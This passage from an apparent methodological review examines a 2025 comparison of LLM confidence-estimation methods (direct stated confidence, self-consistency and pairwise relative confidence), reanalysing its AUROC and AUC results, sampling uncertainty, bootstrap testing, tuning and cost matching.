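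Stated confidence varies with how a model is asked for it. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 models, found that three Gemma 3 models passed a validity check when they had to keep or withdraw an answer and bet on it. When they stated confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU questions, their AUROCs were only 0.498, 0.505 and 0.565.

Other studies compare the two absolute methods but don't test relative confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* tests both methods and self-verification on models including OpenAI's open GPT-OSS.

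*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared self-consistency with direct confidence in small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, using 842 questions that included factual questions and expert-level reasoning problems. It measured separation by resolution, which is higher when answers with different confidence scores also differ in accuracy. Self-consistency, measured as agreement among ten samples, had a resolution of 0.064, twice the 0.032 of stated confidence, but its ECE was also about twice as high. The 2025 comparison also found that self-consistency separated right answers from wrong ones better than direct confidence did.

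Ghosh and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence depended on the scale used. Confidence given as a number from 0 to 100 had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with confidence given as one of five verbal labels. Anyone repeating the three-way comparison would therefore need to try several direct prompts before crediting any gain to relative confidence.

Newer models may also leave less room for improvement over direct confidence. *ConfidenceBench* found that the Brier score of stated confidence improved from 0.183 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.145 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though accuracy fell slightly, from 70.8% to 69.0%. The confidence scores must therefore have become better at separating correct from incorrect answers, better calibrated, or both. Only better separation would raise the AUC of direct confidence, the baseline for relative confidence.

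## Checks on the comparison

In the 2025 comparison, relative confidence raised the average AUC by 3.5 points over direct confidence and by 1.7 points over self-consistency. The gain over direct confidence appears in every check the paper's tables allow. The gain over self-consistency is much less robust because it depends heavily on one model, mostly disappears on another measure, and may come partly from differences in the answers rather than in the confidence scores.

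### AUROC results

In an appendix, Shrivastava and colleagues also report each method's AUROC, averaged over the fourteen question sets. The table uses TrueSkill for relative confidence because neither of the other two aggregation methods had a higher AUROC on any model. The last two columns and the bottom row are calculated from the paper's tables, and differences are in percentage points.

| Model | Direct | Self-consistency | Relative | Relative minus self-consistency, AUROC | Relative minus self-consistency, AUC |
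|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 | −1.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 | −1.1 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| **Mean** | **0.645** | **0.741** | **0.753** | **1.2** | **1.6** |
| **Mean without Llama** | **0.663** | **0.733** | **0.727** | **−0.6** | **0.8** |

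Relative confidence has a higher AUROC than direct confidence for all five models, but self-consistency has the highest AUROC for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude. Relative confidence has the highest average AUROC only because of Llama. Without Llama, the average for self-consistency is slightly higher.

The AUC gain over self-consistency roughly halves when Llama is left out. Leaving out any other single model changes the gain by less than half a point.

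A reasonable explanation for Llama's large gain over direct confidence is that its stated confidence was the worst of the five models' at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it had the most room to improve. The other models roughly fit this pattern, since Gemini and GPT-4 had the next weakest stated confidence and the next largest AUROC gains from relative confidence. But this does not explain Llama's gain over self-consistency. Self-consistency had already raised Llama's AUROC to 0.774, level with GPT-4o's, and relative confidence was still 8.2 points higher.

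### Why AUC and AUROC disagree

For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, self-consistency has the higher AUROC and relative confidence has the higher AUC. This can happen in two ways.

AUC depends on how accurate the answers are as well as how well the method ranks them. Suppose relative confidence scores answers that are 80% accurate and achieves 40% of the possible gain in AUC over random ranking. Its AUC is then 0.871. If self-consistency achieves 45% of the possible gain but its answers are only 78% accurate, its AUC is 0.867. Self-consistency ranks its answers better in this example but has a lower AUC because its answers are less accurate.

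The mistakes may also fall at different points in the ranking, which matters because AUC penalises those near the top most. Self-consistency could rank answers better overall and still give its highest scores to a few wrong ones. This is plausible because a wrong answer repeated in all 15 samples gets full agreement.

Direct and relative confidence score the same answers, so the 3.5-point gain comes from better ranking alone. Self-consistency chooses its answers by voting, so it may score different ones. The comparison with self-consistency understates relative confidence's advantage in ranking if voting made the answers more accurate, and overstates it if voting made them less accurate. Shrivastava and colleagues do not report the accuracy of either set of answers, so readers cannot tell which happened.

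AUC alone constrains accuracy only loosely. For Llama on GPQA, the AUC was 0.356 with direct confidence, 0.454 with relative confidence and 0.293 with self-consistency. The formulas for the best and worst possible rankings give a possible accuracy range of 16% to 71% for the single replies and about 9% to 66% for the voted answers.

Llama's self-consistency result on GPQA is strangely low. Either its voted answers were right less than 30% of the time, hardly better than guessing among GPQA's four options, or its scores ranked the answers worse than random scores would be expected to. A fault in the sampling or in the software that read the replies could also produce such a low figure. Publishing the accuracy would narrow down the possible explanations.

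AUC can still be used to choose between complete systems, but the paper's claim is about confidence estimation. A user can also take the majority answer from self-consistency and score it with relative confidence. The benefit depends on how much voting changes accuracy, which the paper does not report.

### Llama's small gain in AUC

Relative confidence raised Llama's AUROC by 28.1 points over direct confidence but its AUC by only 6.1. For the other four models together, AUC rose by about 0.45 points for each point gained in AUROC. At that rate, Llama's AUC would have risen by about 12.5 points, twice the actual gain. With TrueSkill, GPT-4 and Llama have the same AUC, 0.823, but their AUROCs are 0.719 and 0.856. These comparisons are calculated from the paper's tables, and the paper contains no explanation for the mismatch.

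Less accurate answers cannot explain Llama's small gain in AUC, because both methods score the same replies. The gains in AUROC may have come mainly from easy question sets. If a model is right 96% of the time, replacing a random ranking with a perfect one raises the AUROC by 50 points but the AUC by only 3.9. Each set counts equally in both averages, so large improvements on a few easy sets would raise the average AUROC much more than the average AUC. Alternatively, relative confidence may have moved most of Llama's mistakes down the ranking but left a few at the very top. The AUROC for each question set would help to separate these explanations, but the paper gives only the averages.

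Llama's self-consistency results show an even larger mismatch. The AUROC was 19.9 points higher than with direct confidence, but the AUC was only 1.2 points higher. Voting may have improved the ranking and made the answers less accurate, but the mismatch is weaker evidence of this because relative confidence also produced a mismatch without changing any answers.

### How much could be chance?

The 2025 paper reports no confidence intervals. If a model is right 85% of the time, its measured accuracy on 250 questions has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The AUC is noisier because it gives some mistakes much more weight than others. If the confidence scores were random and had no ties, the AUC's standard error at the same accuracy would be about 3.2 points.

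The difference between two methods' AUCs is less noisy than either AUC alone, because both methods are tested on the same questions and a batch of unusually hard ones lowers both AUCs. If the correlation between the two AUCs is 0.8, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points on one set of 250 questions. Averaging over fourteen sets of that size reduces it to about half a point for one model. These figures are rough, because the correlation of 0.8 is an assumption and some of the sets have fewer than 250 questions.

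A gap of one or two points between methods on a single question set is weak evidence that one is better, and many of the 70 combinations of model and question set have gaps of that size. Even if two methods were equally good everywhere, about three or four of 70 comparisons would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The average gains are less likely to result from the particular questions drawn.

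The choice of models and subjects also introduces chance variation. Five models are limited evidence about whether relative confidence will help on a new one. The next table gives 95% intervals for the average gain, first treating the five models as a sample of similar models and then treating the fourteen question sets as a sample of similar subjects. All the figures use TrueSkill and are calculated from the paper's tables.

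| Gain in AUC from relative confidence | Average | Interval across models | Interval across question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over direct confidence | 3.5 | 1.2 to 5.8 | 2.0 to 5.0 |
| Over self-consistency | 1.6 | −0.8 to 4.0 | −0.4 to 3.6 |

Both intervals for the gain over self-consistency include zero, while those for the gain over direct confidence do not. Averaged over the five models, relative confidence beats direct confidence on all fourteen sets. The intervals are approximate because Shrivastava and colleagues did not choose the models or subjects at random, and because one large value can strongly affect such small samples. Llama's result on chemistry, one of the 70 combinations of model and set, accounts for 23% of the average gain over self-consistency, and the chemistry set has only 100 questions.

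### A bootstrap test

The usual way to measure this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new test sets from the existing one. From a set of 250 questions, the software draws 250 at random with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the AUC of both methods on this new set and records the difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the interval excludes zero, the choice of test questions alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

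Both methods have to be scored on the same draw of questions each time, so that differences in difficulty between draws largely cancel. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) follows this rule when it tests whether a model's internal states help to predict errors. It draws whole groups of related records 20,000 times, and uses each draw for every predictor and all three repetitions of the experiment. The 2025 comparison would need something similar, because five models answered the same questions. Each question drawn should include the results of all five models. Drawing separately for each model would treat one hard question as five independent pieces of evidence.

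Two other papers from 2026 show how wide such intervals are. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* tested five confidence methods on Llama 3.3 70B with 2,000 questions about tables. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.752, with an interval from 0.724 to 0.778. Stated confidence and self-verification scored well below that interval, between 0.52 and 0.57. But two other methods that also use several requests had AUROCs of about 0.74 to 0.75, and the intervals are too wide to rank these two and self-consistency.

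*Pinocchio* (2026) reports an AUROC interval from 0.847 to 0.879 for its own method on 1,953 examples, and its closest competitor on the full test set was 21.4 points behind. In the 2025 comparison, the AUROC gaps are only 1.1 to 1.3 points on four of the five models, with at most 3,500 questions for each. An interval for the difference between two methods would be narrower than one for a single method, but gaps this small could still be noise. Self-consistency's lead on GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude could equally be noise.

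*Pinocchio* also limits its paired tests to methods that scored the same examples, so its significance claims leave out two sampling methods that ran on a subset of 1,376 examples. Phalod similarly gives bootstrap intervals for the AUROC difference between self-verification and average log-probability, which both score the same answers.

A bootstrap on stored scores misses some of the randomness in relative confidence. Each score depends on which 15 opponents a question drew, and new opponents would give somewhat different scores. Self-consistency has the same problem because its 15 samples are also random. The remedy is to run both methods several times and average the results, as *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* does with its three repetitions.

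### Tuning and selection

Shrivastava and colleagues tuned the aggregation methods where a question set had enough spare questions. They tried 1 to 20 passes through the comparisons for Elo and up to 20 optimisation steps for Bradley-Terry. For TrueSkill, they considered four values for each of three constants, which allows 64 combinations. In each case they kept the setting with the highest AUC.

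Tuning for AUC may have helped relative confidence more on AUC than on AUROC, where it compares less favorably with self-consistency. The effect is probably small, because an AUC computed on 100 questions is noisy and tuning can reliably identify only settings that are much better than the rest.

The researchers had also done some tuning of the prompt for direct confidence and self-consistency, which they picked in 2023 using question sets that included several of these fourteen. The 2025 paper describes no such search for the comparison prompt, so the absolute methods had an advantage in prompt selection.

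Relative confidence may have beaten a weaker version of self-consistency than a careful user would run. The rule for combining the samples in self-consistency came from earlier work, apparently without tuning. If it was the weighted rule, unanimous answers all tied at 1, and the plain average of agreement and stated confidence that Del and colleagues tested would have separated them. With 100 labelled questions, a user could choose the better of the two rules as easily as settings for TrueSkill.

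Quoting the best of three aggregation methods for each model matters much less, since it adds only 0.1 points to the gain over self-consistency.

### Matching the cost

Shrivastava and colleagues gave relative confidence and self-consistency the same number of requests. With 15 requests per question, relative confidence gets about 30 results for each question, because each comparison counts for two questions, while self-consistency gets 15. The extra results are an advantage of relative confidence rather than a flaw in the test, because users pay per request.

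Requests can differ in length, however. A comparison prompt contains two questions, but the self-consistency prompt has longer instructions and examples. The fixed text in the published prompts is about 120 words for self-consistency and 36 for a comparison, so the two prompts are about equally long when a question and its options total about 80 words. A comparison prompt is shorter for short everyday questions and more than a third longer for 200-word medical cases. Counting words or tokens would be fairer than counting requests, but it should not change the results much on most question sets.

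When the researchers tuned the aggregation for relative confidence, they needed answers and comparisons for another 100 questions. At 16 requests per question, including the one for the answer, tuning adds 1,600 requests to the 4,000 for a set of 250. That is a substantial addition for one small exam, but less so for someone who uses the method on thousands of similar questions.

Papers that try to match the compute used by each method can still leave some of it out. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) tests whether a model's direct answer agrees with the answer it reaches by solving the same question in two steps. This check takes three requests, and the paper presents self-consistency with three samples as the baseline of equal compute. But the score it compares with that baseline combines the check with the same three samples, so it needs six requests. The combined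 score also beat self-consistency with ten samples, though by less, so the paper's result does not depend on the three-sample comparison alone.

### Comparing scores on the same answers

The accuracy problem has a partial solution that needs no new requests. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* describes ways to compare the calibration of two models that differ in accuracy, and two of these comparisons could be adapted to confidence methods.

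One way to equalize accuracy is to keep only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. In that paper's comparisons between models, this kept a median of 78% of the questions. The share should be higher here, because a majority vote usually agrees with the same model's single reply. However, this method discards the questions where voting changed whether the answer was right, and confidence may matter most on those.

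The other way keeps every question but gives right and wrong answers different weights. If the voted answers are 80% accurate and the single replies are 78% accurate, each right voted answer gets a weight of 78/80, or 0.975, and each wrong one gets 22/20, or 1.1. The weighted accuracy is then 78%, matching the single replies, so a weighted AUC would reflect only the ranking. This assumes that the extra mistakes would have been ranked like the existing ones.

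*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* made 120 comparisons between models on ECE. In about 72% of them, at least one of its three ways of controlling for accuracy changed which model won. The paper did not test AUC or selective prediction, so this share is not direct evidence about the 2025 results.

A new experiment could avoid the problem entirely by keeping the single temperature-0 reply as the answer for every method and using the 15 samples only to score it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin define self-consistency in this way:

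confidence = (1 + number of samples that match the fixed answer) / (1 + number of samples)

The fixed answer counts as one vote for itself. If 12 of 15 further samples match it, its confidence is 13/16, or 0.81. If only 3 match it, its confidence is 0.25, even if most of the other samples agree on a different answer.

Bottman and colleagues used this kind of design on twelve models and four question sets. They judged every confidence score by how well it predicted whether the same temperature-0 answer was correct. Adding their two-step check to three-sample self-consistency raised the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (another name for AUC) by 8.6 to 9.6 points and AUROC by 9.2 to 16.4. They bootstrapped over the twelve models instead of the questions, so their intervals describe how the gain varies from one model to another. All the intervals excluded zero.

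The same design would suit relative confidence if the researchers added a baseline and a second run. The baseline would average the stated confidence of the samples, out of the 15, that support the fixed answer. In the second run, every method would score the majority answer. The comparison prompt shows the model its own answers, so the researchers would have to repeat each comparison that involves an answer changed by the vote. The second run would show whether relative confidence still helps a user who has already generated the samples.
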